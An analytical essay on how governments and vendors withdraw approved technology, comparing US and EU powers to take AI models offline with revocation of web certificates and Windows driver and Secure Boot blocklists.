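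The administration's promise of no licensing was probably legally consistent with its later decision to force a model offline. In the Federal Register text, the disclaimer covers only the section on testing frontier models, and another section preserves any authority that agencies already have by law. If the export statute covers hosted models, the order did not prevent the department from using it.

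The White House finished the testing framework in August but would not disclose who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on October 13 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and it was unclear which models it covered. The White House planned in August to exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). If that exemption survived, the government would test least the models that are hardest to withdraw later. Open-source developers also mostly missed the private preview that larger companies received (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

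Critics say that the framework and the export letter together amount to a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes this argument most fully. Conner also wrote this piece, so the two articles are not independent support. The critics point to OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wider release. A company that has just watched the government disable a rival's product may not feel free to refuse a request to limit its own release.

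The White House says the framework is voluntary, and the text of the order supports this. No law penalizes a developer merely for staying out, and OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step. The company may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as getting help with testing or maintaining good relations with a large customer.

The critics have shown that the government can strongly influence when a model is released. They have less evidence of a settled system, because the GPT-5.6 release is a single case and the framework's terms are secret. When a model is withdrawn, this uncertainty leaves its developer worse off in one respect than open licensing would. A formal licence has written conditions, and its holder can usually contest its revocation. A developer with only informal approval might not know which condition it had broken, or whether any conditions existed.

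### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to order a model offline.

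California law could help enforce a withdrawal, because the state can penalize a developer for breaking its own published plan. If a company promises to suspend a model when testers find a certain kind of flaw and then keeps selling it, California could seek a penalty. A company that makes no such promise avoids this risk, which gives developers a reason to keep their plans vague.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final deal with the governor dropped this ban. Illinois's law appears to take the same approach of requiring plans and reports. An attorney general in any of these states might use general consumer-protection law to ask a court to stop a dangerous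 product, but this would be slower and less predictable.

### How the routes compare

Only three of these routes include a power to remove a model or system that is already in use.

| | Article 93 (EU) | High-risk rules (EU, mostly from December 2027) | Export-control letter (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A breach of the provider's duties, or a systemic risk | A breach of the rules, or a danger to health, safety or rights | A risk that foreign military intelligence will get the technology, or a need to control an emerging technology |
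| Evidence | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate"; an evaluation must come before an order to reduce a risk | An evaluation of the system by the authority | The government's own judgement, which it need not publish |
| Speed | No fixed deadline, probably months | At most 15 working days to obey an order | Less than five hours in June 2026 |
| Right to be heard | Normally at least 10 working days, but afterwards in an emergency | The same | None beforehand; the company can apply for a licence |
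| Downloaded copies | Providers only | Can also bind professional users | Very little |

Both EU routes use the same hearing rule, which comes from general EU product law. In an emergency the authority can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Nobody has tested how the Commission would apply this exception to an AI model.

American courts offer companies less protection. The 2018 export statute exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A company that disputes the evidence therefore has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, and a court may never examine whether the flaw was serious.

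The high-risk rules cover downloaded copies best because an authority can give orders to the organizations that use a system as well as to its provider. It could order a hospital to stop using flawed software that runs on the hospital's own server. Under Article 93, the Commission can act only against the model's provider, which may not know who downloaded it. None of these powers disables a copy held by someone who ignores the order.

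The American letter led to a worldwide shutdown, but a provider could comply with an EU withdrawal by blocking only customers in the EU. That would probably leave users in other countries exposed to the flaw.

### Emergency powers or a statutory process

The case for fast powers is that some harm cannot be undone. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. A hearing that took ten working days would have left Fable 5 online for two weeks after Amazon's warning, and attackers could have done great damage in that time if the bypass was as bad as some officials feared. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

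Critics of such powers worry about abuse as well as mistakes. The Center imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. If the evidence is secret, outsiders can't tell a real emergency from a vendetta. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court before June. Just Security adds that large developers may be comfortable with informal decisions because they have access to the officials who make them and smaller competitors do not.

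Hoefer mainly worries that a series of urgent decisions can become a rule that nobody has debated. The government has not said whether it restricts any model with a dangerous ability, or only a model that gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic used the second standard to defend Fable 5, and its severity scale for jailbreaks uses the same standard. Under the first, officials could restrict almost any leading model. The first is also easier to apply, because officials don't have to compare the model with everything else available, so an agency in a hurry will tend to choose it.

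A statute could settle this question in advance and still allow officials to act within hours. The Center wants Congress to create a temporary power with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. It would apply the same safeguards to restrictions on open-weight models. Lawmakers have introduced several relevant bills, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes another, by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

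A short time limit on emergency orders may be the most useful safeguard. If an order lapsed after seven days unless a court extended it, officials could still have taken Fable 5 offline on June 12. To keep it offline past June 19, they would have had to show a judge their evidence and explain what Anthropic had to do to restore the model.

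## Revocation lists and approvals that expire: lessons from web certificates

After an authority withdraws an approval, everyone who relies on it still has to find out. Websites have faced this problem since the 1990s. Every secure website has a certificate, and a browser that doesn't learn that a certificate has been revoked will trust it until it expires. In the mid-2010s, most browsers missed most revocations. Revocation lists have improved since then, but the industry has concluded that short lifetimes are more dependable and is cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47.

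### How a browser finds out

A certificate authority is a company or nonprofit that checks whether an applicant controls a web address, then signs a certificate linking the address to the site's public key. Anyone who steals the matching secret key can impersonate the site for as long as browsers accept the certificate. The owner can ask the authority to revoke the certificate, and browsers can learn of the revocation in three ways.

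The oldest way to check whether a certificate has been revoked is the revocation list. Each certificate includes the address of the issuing authority's list, and the browser downloads the whole list to look up one serial number. The authority doesn't learn which site the user is visiting, but the download can be slow. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, found that the list for a typical certificate was 51 kilobytes and that the largest was 76 megabytes. Unless the browser has saved a recent copy, it must finish the download before it can safely open the page.

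With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser instead queries the authority about a single certificate. The answer is tiny, but the browser has to wait for it. *CRLite*, from Firefox maker Mozilla, puts the typical delay at 100 milliseconds. The query also reveals to the authority which site someone at a particular internet address is about to visit. Most queries are unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read them too.

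A variant called stapling avoids most of these problems. As Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* explains, the website gets the signed answer from the authority and sends it to each visitor with the certificate. However, the site's administrator has to turn stapling on. In March 2015, only about 5% of certificates were on any server that supported it.

The third way is for the browser's maker to collect the authorities' lists and send a condensed version to every browser in advance. The browser then checks certificates on the user's device, which is fast and private. To keep the list small, browser makers for years left out most revocations. Google introduced such a list for Chrome, called CRLSets, in 2013 and limited it to 250 kilobytes.

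### Why browsers came to fail open

Sometimes a browser can't check whether a certificate has been revoked because the certificate authority's server is down or the network blocks the query. If the browser then refuses to open the page, it looks broken to the user, especially if a rival browser opens the same page. Most browser makers therefore chose to fail open, which means loading the page anyway. ISRG, the nonprofit behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, relied on this when it announced plans to end OCSP, its service for answering these queries. It told users that most OCSP software would keep working without an answer.

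Failing open makes a revocation check nearly useless against a capable attacker. An attacker usually has to intercept the victim's connection to use a stolen key, and can then also block the check. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* attributes this argument to Adam Langley, a Google engineer, and it helps explain why Chrome stopped making live checks for most certificates.

Liu and colleagues accepted the argument but thought browsers should fail closed. Users would then know about the risk, and website owners would press their authorities to run more reliable servers. Browser makers objected that those servers would become single points of failure, and that attackers could make many websites unreachable by overloading one server. Liu and colleagues replied that authorities could spread copies of their lists over many servers. This would help against overload, but not if the user's own network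 blocked the query.

### What owners did after Heartbleed

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its secret key, without leaving a trace. The owners of all affected sites needed to patch the software, get a certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate, but few did all three.

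*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues) examined certificates from the million most popular web domains and found 107,712 that Heartbleed had put at risk. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced only 27% of them and revoked less than 13%. Among owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed, 60% did not revoke the old one, so anyone who had stolen its key could still have used it. About 4% of the replacements reused the old key, which might already have been stolen.

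Revocations dropped every weekend, which suggests that they had to wait for people to act. The authorities' equipment was not the main cause of delay, since 95% of the authorities had signed a new revocation list within the previous day. Dumitraș (2014), one of Zhang's coauthors, concluded that the system was "ill prepared for handling mass revocations". Without revocation, some of the exposed certificates would have stayed valid until 2020.

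### What browsers did with the news

Liu and colleagues traced revocations through to the browser, using 74 scans of the internet from October 2013 to March 2015 that contained about 5.1 million valid website certificates. By the end of that period, certificate authorities had revoked more than 8% of the certificates that had not yet expired, mostly because of Heartbleed, up from just over 1% before it.

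The researchers then built 244 test cases and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser both checked every certificate it should have and refused to connect whenever it couldn't get an answer. Internet Explorer did best. Firefox never downloaded revocation lists, and for ordinary certificates it made OCSP queries only about the website's own certificate, not those of the authorities above it. Chrome made few or no live checks on ordinary certificates. None of the mobile browsers checked whether certificates had been revoked. Android browsers asked for a stapled answer but connected even when that answer was "revoked".

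Chrome's pushed list did little to fill the gap. It contained only 0.35% of the 11.5 million revocations the researchers had collected, and 41 of the 392 revocations for the 1,000 most popular sites. Of the revocations it did include, Google added more than 90% within two days, but it often removed them long before the certificate expired.

Liu and colleagues describe a vicious circle behind these results. Browsers rarely checked whether certificates had been revoked, so website owners saw little reason to revoke them, and the rarity of revocations gave browser makers little reason to check.

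### What has changed since 2015

These measurements are now out of date, especially for Firefox. In 2025 Mozilla turned on CRLite, a pushed revocation list, for all desktop users. It covers every revoked certificate that appears in the public logs of issued certificates. Firefox updates it every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kilobytes a day. The certificate authorities' own lists, about 3,000 of them, total 300 megabytes.

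According to Mozilla, Chrome's list still contained only about 1% of revocations in 2025. Mozilla competes with Google, but the figure is consistent with the earlier study. Google tries to select the most important revocations, but Mozilla argues that nobody can do this reliably because about half of all revocations have no stated reason. The publisher of a list of withdrawn AI models could avoid this problem by always giving the reason.

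Certificate authorities are phasing out OCSP. In 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, made it optional and required authorities to publish revocation lists instead. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. Aas (2025) gives privacy as the main reason in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. Let's Encrypt did not record who visited which site, but a government could have forced it to. Google's certificate authority postponed the same step until May 2026 because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

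### Certificates that expire sooner

A web certificate contains its expiry date, which the browser compares with the clock. This check doesn't depend on receiving a message, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking one. A browser that relies on a revocation list keeps trusting a certificate if the list doesn't arrive, whereas expiry ends that trust unless the owner obtains a new certificate.

The CA/Browser Forum used this argument when it voted in April 2025 to shorten certificates' lives. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) describes revocation services as unreliable and expiry dates as "incredibly reliable". It adds that a certificate records what was true when the authority issued it, which becomes less likely to be true as time passes. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out the timetable. The maximum life fell from 398 days to 200 on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days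 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted in favour, as did 25 authorities, while five abstained.

Some certificates already expire much sooner. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) created a category of short-lived certificates that authorities don't have to revoke. These could last up to ten days at first, and the limit has been seven days since March 2026. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last six days.

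Expiry also invalidates bad certificates that nobody revokes. *Understanding Adversary Behavior and Security Threats in Public Key Infrastructures* (Kim, 2020) studied certificates that phishing sites had used between 2017 and 2019. By October 2019, about 60% had expired, and authorities had revoked only 2.3% of the rest. Many of the expired certificates had probably done their damage before they expired, since a phishing site can be useful to criminals for just a few days. A six-day certificate would have helped more than a one-year certificate, though a criminal who still controls the site can usually renew it.

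The main objection is that website owners have to renew more often. TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority that abstained from the vote, called the cut from 100 days to 47 "too drastic". AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* reports that TWCA feared owners who couldn't automate renewal might give up encryption. Browsers warn users more prominently about an expired certificate than about a site with no encryption, so a careless owner might see dropping encryption as an improvement.

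### DigiCert's mass revocation in July 2024

In July 2024 DigiCert, a large certificate authority, found a mistake in one of its checks on applicants. Customers could prove they controlled a web address by adding a random value to the address's public records (DigiCert, 2024), but in some cases DigiCert had left out an underscore that should have come before the value. According to SANS, a security training company, the error affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers and was very unlikely to cause any harm.

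The CA/Browser Forum's rules still gave DigiCert only 24 hours to revoke them all. The Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) had relaxed this deadline for some problems that pose no immediate threat, but not for this one. DigiCert also had reason to be strict. A month earlier, Chrome had announced that it would stop trusting another authority, Entrust, partly because of late revocations, as *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) points out.

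DigiCert warned its customers on the evening of July 29 (UTC). According to *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's public report on what followed, many customers didn't see the warning in time and some mistook the email for phishing. Most replaced their certificates by hand and could not finish within a day.

One of them, Alegeus Technologies, went to court the next morning. It argued that revocation would cut millions of people off from their healthcare accounts, that the error was DigiCert's fault and that waiting seven days would do no harm. The court granted a temporary restraining order the same day. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) notes that the court had not seen all the contract documents and that the industry's rules require customers to accept immediate revocation in such cases.

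The order protected only Alegeus's certificates, but less than an hour later DigiCert gave all its customers until August 3. Operators of critical infrastructure had also told DigiCert that they could not replace their certificates without serious interruptions. DigiCert tried to limit the extra time to exceptional cases, but so many customers claimed exceptional circumstances that its staff could not review the claims, and on August 1 it stopped trying. It revoked the last website certificates on August 3, five days after the warning.

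In the public discussion of Rowley's report, one critic argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards, leaving them no time to sue. That would have met the deadline, but important services would have failed without warning because of an error that probably endangered nobody. The critic's approach would be much easier to defend if a key had been stolen.

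Rowley mainly blames the lack of automation. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) has since required each authority to have a plan for mass revocation and test it every year. Since December 2025, each authority has also had to declare publicly that it has a plan. Mozilla already required such plans. In *MRSP 3.0*, a public discussion of Mozilla's draft policy, one participant objected to proposed trial revocations because customers' contracts did not allow an authority to revoke working certificates just for practice. The new rules do not prevent another customer from going to court.

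### How long a revoked certificate stays trusted

Suppose an authority publishes a new revocation list every P hours, and a browser keeps each copy for C hours. If the authority revokes a certificate just after publishing a list, the revocation does not appear until the next list, P hours later. A browser that downloads the old list just before the new one comes out will use it for another C hours. The longest delay is therefore P + C hours. If the timing is random, the average delay is half of that.

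The Forum's rules require a new list within 24 hours of a revocation. If a browser keeps each copy for a day, the delay is at most 24 + 24 = 48 hours and averages about 24. Firefox's 12-hour updates reduce the maximum to 36 hours, plus the time Mozilla needs to collect and compress the lists. The 2023 rules let an authority issue a list valid for up to ten days, so a program that kept every list until it expired could be ten days behind.

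Without a revocation list, a certificate that lasts N days can stay trusted for up to N days after the authority should have withdrawn it. The average delay is about N/2 days if the problem is equally likely to arise on any day.

| Certificate lasts | Longest delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days (the limit until March 2026) | 398 days | 199 days |
| 200 days (the limit now) | 200 days | 100 days |
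| 47 days (the limit from March 2029) | 47 days | 23.5 days |
| 6 days | 6 days | 3 days |

The averages assume that owners renew on the last day. Careful owners renew earlier, so a thief who steals the key to the newest certificate can use it for longer on average. If an owner renews a 47-day certificate every 30 days, the newest one has between 17 and 47 days left, or 32 on average.

A working revocation list stops browsers from trusting a bad certificate much sooner than a 47-day expiry date does. Expiry limits how long the certificate is trusted by browsers that never get the list, so it makes sense to use both.

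### The same calculation for an AI model

Nobody has measured how quickly users of AI models learn that an approval has been withdrawn, so what follows is inferred from web certificates. Suppose a laboratory approved a model for summarizing patients' notes and later withdrew its approval. The laboratory publishes a list of withdrawn approvals every 24 hours, and each hospital's server applies the list as soon as it downloads it.

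| What the hospital's server does | Longest delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the list daily | 2 days | 1 day |
| Checks the list weekly | 8 days | 4 days |
| Never checks; approval lasts a year | 365 days | About 6 months |
| Never checks; approval lasts a week | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| Never checks; approval has no end date | No limit | No limit |

A server that never checks the revocation list but needs a new approval every week does slightly better than one that checks the list weekly, provided the first server checks the expiry date while the model is running. The table leaves out the time the laboratory takes to judge the flaw.

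Approvals for AI models are harder to renew than web certificates. Software can confirm in seconds that a certificate's owner still controls the web address, but retesting an AI model may take weeks. A weekly renewal could therefore only mean that the laboratory has not changed its mind. That would still be useful, but it would mean very little if the laboratory renewed automatically and nobody was reading reports of new flaws.

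Web certificates also depend on a few browser makers, who can update hundreds of millions of devices and can refuse to trust a careless authority. No company has similar control over the many programs that run AI models. A website owner can also replace a revoked certificate with an equivalent one, often within minutes, whereas a hospital may have no equally good model to switch to. Hospitals would therefore probably resist a withdrawal at least as strongly as DigiCert's customers did.

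### The price of failing closed

At its busiest in 2025, Let's Encrypt's OCSP service handled more than 140,000 queries a second. If the service had gone down for an hour at that rate and all the software using it had failed closed, about 500 million checks would have failed. Fewer people would have been affected, since one person can trigger many checks, but a fault at one nonprofit would still have stopped sites all over the world from working.

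Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the AI model on servers that check the laboratory's list once a day, at times spread evenly over 24 hours, and fail closed. During a six-hour outage of the list, 250 hospitals would try to check it and lose the model, for three hours on average. A two-day outage would stop the model at all 1,000 hospitals, for 36 hours on average. If the servers failed open, no hospital would lose the model during an outage, but anyone who could block a server's connection could keep a flawed model running there indefinitely.

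The laboratory could compromise by letting each server rely on its last successful check for three days while still trying to check every day. No hospital would then lose the model in an outage shorter than two days. An attacker who blocked the connection could keep a withdrawn model running for at most four days: one day before the next list appeared and three days during which the server relied on its last check. Servers with a working connection would still stop within two days.

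## Blocklists on devices and why they lag

Microsoft keeps two blocklists of programs that computers used to accept but that are no longer safe to run. One covers drivers, which are programs with deep access to the machine, and the other covers software that starts the computer. Both have lagged by years. Until October 2022, many fully updated Windows machines had a driver list from 2019. Microsoft fixed a flaw in its start-up software in January 2022, but by August 2026 it had not set a date for making all machines reject the flawed versions.

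### How Windows refuses a driver

A driver lets Windows work with hardware such as a printer or graphics card. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a program can control almost everything on the machine. Since Windows Vista, 64-bit versions of Windows have required a digital signature on every kernel driver. But a correctly signed driver can still have a flaw that attackers can use.

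The blocklist covers drivers that Windows must refuse to load even though they are signed. Microsoft lists drivers with known flaws, malicious drivers, certificates used to sign malware, and drivers that get around Windows' security rules without being malicious. Its security teams confirm the flaws. Outsiders report some of them through a public reporting centre that Microsoft (2021) set up. Anyone can ask Microsoft to change an entry once a fixed version of the driver is available.

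Windows checks the list before loading a driver. A driver that is already running when a new list arrives keeps running until the computer restarts.

The blocklist began as an optional feature of Windows 10 and worked only on machines with certain security settings, such as memory integrity, which protects the kernel. Since the 2022 Windows 11 update, it has been on by default on all devices, though users can turn it off. Microsoft usually updates the list with each major Windows release, once or twice a year. It occasionally sends out changes between releases, and people who want the newest list can install it as an optional update. For everyone else, a driver that just misses a release may stay off the list for six months or more.

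The list on an ordinary machine is also shorter than the one Microsoft publishes, because Microsoft holds some entries back while driver makers move their customers to fixed versions. The public catalogue of software flaws lists this difference itself as a vulnerability, in an entry reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2022-50238*. Microsoft replies in the entry that general users get a smaller list to avoid compatibility problems, while organizations can apply the full one at their own risk.

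### The years when updates did not arrive

In December 2021 Microsoft wrote that Windows Update automatically sent its vulnerable driver blocklist to several kinds of machine, including those with memory integrity turned on. The security researcher Will Dormann found that Windows never downloaded a newer list than the one that came with the installed version. A fully updated copy of Windows 10 version 21H2 had rules dated December 12, 2019, according to The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for three years*.

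In October 2022 Microsoft acknowledged that it had been updating its driver blocklist only for full releases of Windows. It issued an update that gave older versions of Windows the same list as the newest version. It is unclear how many machines attackers had broken into with drivers that a current list would have blocked.

Owners had little reason to suspect a problem, because the protection was on and Windows had every available update. To notice it, someone had to check the blocklist's version.

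### A driver whose certificate expired in 2010

In February 2026 the security company Huntress responded to a break-in where attackers used an old driver from EnCase, a tool for forensic investigators. The driver's signing certificate dated from December 2006 and expired in January 2010, and its issuer later revoked it, but Windows still loaded the driver. Huntress and its client stopped the intruders before they could deploy ransomware.

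The expiry date did not matter because Windows treats signed software differently from websites. The driver's signature included a timestamp from an independent service, showing that the maker had signed it while the certificate was valid. Windows accepts such a signature indefinitely. Without this rule, software would stop working when its maker's certificate expired, even if the maker had gone out of business and could not sign it again.

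The revocation made no difference either, because the kernel doesn't check revocation lists. Huntress explains that drivers load before the computer has a network connection, and that checking would make start-up much slower. But the kernel ignores a revocation list even if an administrator has already saved it on the machine.

A compatibility rule also allowed the driver to load despite its age. Starting with Windows 10 version 1607 in 2016, Microsoft required makers to submit new kernel drivers to it for signing. To keep older hardware and software working, it exempted drivers whose certificates were issued before July 29, 2015 under the older "cross-signed" programme, which relied on outside certificate authorities that Microsoft had endorsed.

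Microsoft relies on the blocklist instead of revocation checks, which lets it block one driver without disabling its maker's other products. But someone first has to find and report the bad driver. It is unclear whether the EnCase driver was on the list at the time, or whether the victim's machines were enforcing the list.

### Microsoft's changes in 2026

A month after Huntress published the case, Microsoft announced that it would end most of the exemption. By default, Windows will load only kernel drivers that have passed Microsoft's own certification programme, plus a list of reputable cross-signed ones (Waxman, 2026, *Advancing Windows driver security*). Microsoft chose the cross-signed drivers on the list using two years of data on which drivers people's computers load. For cross-signed drivers, Microsoft has in effect moved from a blocklist to an allowlist.

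The change arrived with the April 2026 update for recent versions of Windows 11 and for Windows Server 2025. Each machine starts in evaluation mode, in which Windows records the drivers it would have blocked but still loads them. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* originally required 100 hours of use and three restarts before enforcement. By August Microsoft had raised the hours requirement to 250, about six weeks of eight-hour working days. Both counts return to zero whenever the machine loads a driver that the policy would block.

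Windows therefore starts enforcing the policy on a machine only after a period in which the policy would have blocked nothing there. This avoids most breakage, but a machine that uses an unapproved old driver every week may never get the protection. A machine that has finished its evaluation should now block the EnCase driver, unless Microsoft has made an exception for it.

Microsoft has also made the policy easier to turn off. Administrators originally had to disable another protection, Secure Boot, first. Microsoft explained that this requirement stopped malicious software with administrator rights from tampering with the policy. Since the July 2026 update, administrators need only run one command and restart. That helps people whose hardware has stopped working, but it gives up some of the protection against tampering.

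### The list that stops flawed start-up software

The driver blocklist can't protect a computer before Windows starts. Until then, the firmware, software built into the motherboard, controls what may run. With Secure Boot turned on, the firmware checks two lists. The DB contains trusted certificates, and the DBX contains certificates and individual files that are blocked even if the DB would allow them. The DBX is stored in a small amount of permanent memory on the motherboard, so Microsoft can't keep adding entries forever.

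The boot manager is the first part of Windows that the firmware loads. In January 2022 Microsoft fixed a flaw in it but did not add the flawed versions to the DBX. Those versions still had valid signatures, so firmware kept accepting them. In March 2023 the security company ESET confirmed that malware called BlackLotus was exploiting the flaw on fully updated Windows 11 machines (WeLiveSecurity, *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit*, 2023). BlackLotus runs before Windows does, which helps it stay hidden.

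Microsoft then began revoking the old boot managers in stages, listed in its *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023).

| Phase | Start | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial deployment | May 9, 2023 | Administrators could turn on a first set of protections by hand |
| Second deployment | July 11, 2023 | The manual steps became simpler |
| Evaluation | April 9, 2024 | A new method replaced the 2023 protections, for testing |
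| Deployment | July 9, 2024 | Microsoft encouraged organizations to start using the new method |
| Enforcement | No date announced | Windows will revoke the old boot managers automatically, with no way to opt out |

The 2023 protections blocked some boot managers by version number and others through individual DBX entries. Ogbuanya (2024) reports in *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers* that Microsoft later found several ways around them. In April 2024, Microsoft therefore stopped trying to list every flawed version and decided to revoke the 2011 certificate behind all the older boot managers. It said this was more reliable. Revoking the certificate also saves space, since one certificate replaces a long list of files.

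### Why blocking too early stops computers from starting

The 2011 certificate also covers boot managers that people still need. A machine must therefore go through four steps in order:

1. The firmware adds a new certificate, issued in 2023, to the DB.
2. Windows installs a boot manager signed under the new certificate.
3. The firmware adds the 2011 certificate to the DBX.
4. The firmware stores a minimum version number for the boot manager.

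If someone forces the third step first, the firmware rejects the only boot manager on the machine, and the computer won't start. Microsoft's update tools enforce the correct order, but they can't update everything else a computer might start from, so old recovery drives and installation disks stop working after the third step.

Revocation is harder for offices that start computers over a network. Ogbuanya warns that an administrator can't give the network server new start-up files until every machine it supports trusts the 2023 certificate. Until then, any machine that has revoked the 2011 certificate can't start from the server, so one old computer can delay revocation for the whole office.

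Some firmware also fails to process the changes correctly. Microsoft blocked the new protections on computers with Qualcomm processors, and on certain HP machines until their owners installed new firmware. Some VMware virtual machines failed to start after receiving them. An administrator can't undo the revocation while Secure Boot stays on, even by erasing the disk, so Microsoft advises organizations to test one machine of each type first.

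Microsoft also had a reason to think it could wait. An attacker needs administrator rights or physical access before installing BlackLotus, so the flaw doesn't help anyone break in, while a bad revocation could stop many healthy computers from starting. But in early 2026, attackers used a successor called BlackX against diplomatic organizations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, according to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026). The security company Kaspersky, which investigated the attacks, found that they took advantage of organizations that had installed the ordinary updates but not carried out the manual revocation.

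### Where the withdrawal stands now

Microsoft has promised at least six months' notice before enforcement. It had not announced a date by August 2026, so automatic revocation can't start before early 2027, more than five years after the original fix.

The 2011 certificate expired on October 19, 2026, but Kaspersky's researchers point out that the flawed boot managers still load. Only a blocklist entry stops them, as with the EnCase driver.

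Another of the 2011 certificates, which firmware uses to approve changes to the DB and DBX, expired on June 24. Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates that still sit inside* (2026) explains that machines without its replacement start normally but stop receiving new revocations. They also still get regular Windows updates, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft ships new WinRE and Setup updates as Secure Boot certificate deadline*, so their owners may not notice the problem. Microsoft expects most personal computers to get the new certificates automatically.

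### What causes the lag, and how to notice it

Blocklists lag partly because a flawed component can remain trusted for years after everyone has forgotten about it. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* describes 11 old start-up programs, all signed by Microsoft, that attackers could exploit through flaws about ten years old. The programs put most computers with Secure Boot at risk, including those that had never used them. ESET reported them on February 16, 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on June 9, after postponing the planned date by three weeks. Revocation took 16 weeks from the report, much less time than the years the programs had gone unexamined.

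A signed component that is many years old, has no active maintainer and serves no purpose on the machine is a warning sign of flaws that nobody has found yet. For known flaws, operators can compare their drivers with public databases. If a driver with a published flaw still loads, the blocklist is out of date.

Blocklists lag partly because vendors fear breaking working machines. On April 14, 2026, Microsoft started blocking a driver that some backup programs used, more than two years after the driver's flaw was listed in the public catalogue under a 2023 number. Even after that delay, the block stopped those programs from opening backups as virtual drives, though they could often still make backups, according to Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers*.

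With this kind of lag, the list on the machine differs from the full published list. An organization can run the full list in audit mode, which records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. CISA's *Detect and Block Execution of Vulnerable Drivers* recommends this test before enforcement. In the Windows log, event 3076 means the machine loaded a driver the policy would have blocked, and event 3077 means the policy blocked one.

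Faster recovery could make Microsoft less cautious about blocking drivers. *WinHEC Driver Quality Initiative updates for Windows 11*, a summary of Microsoft's plans, describes a way to restore an earlier, working version of a driver through Windows Update, targeted for September 2026. This would help with a security flaw only if the earlier version didn't have it too.

A blocklist entry that identifies one exact file by its hash misses every other version with the same flaw. ESET's 11 programs needed 11 separate hashes in the DBX. The problem shows up when a machine blocks one version of a program but still loads an older one.

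Microsoft's minimum version number deals with this more efficiently. Each new boot manager contains a security version number and doesn't run if that number is below the minimum stored in the firmware. By raising the minimum once, Microsoft can retire every earlier version that includes this check. Raising it doesn't stop boot managers that predate the check, which is one reason Microsoft still has to revoke the 2011 certificate.

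Some devices never receive a new blocklist, and others receive it but can't apply it, for example because of faulty firmware. An "up to date" message can be misleading, so operators should check for the list itself. Event 3099 shows which driver policy a machine has loaded, and event 1037 shows that it has revoked the 2011 certificate. Administrators can also check the DBX directly for that certificate. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), written partly because of BlackLotus, explains how to check Secure Boot settings across an organization.

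### Blocklist or allowlist

Microsoft recommends an allowlist wherever possible and treats its driver blocklist as the fallback. An allowlist helps most with slow discovery, because it blocks a dangerous driver that nobody has reported yet, as long as nobody has approved it. It also works better when entries match exact files, because an unlisted version of a driver doesn't run.

The main argument for a blocklist over an allowlist is that it interferes with much less. Windows runs on so many kinds of machines that Microsoft can't know every driver a factory or hospital needs. An allowlist that omitted one of those drivers could stop a useful machine from working, although a blocklist that omits a dangerous driver lets it run. Someone must also add each new version to an allowlist, and if that takes a week, security patches arrive a week late.

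An allowlist does little about machines that don't update. Suppose Microsoft approves a driver, finds a flaw and removes the driver from the list. A machine with last year's allowlist will keep loading the driver, just as a machine with last year's blocklist would.

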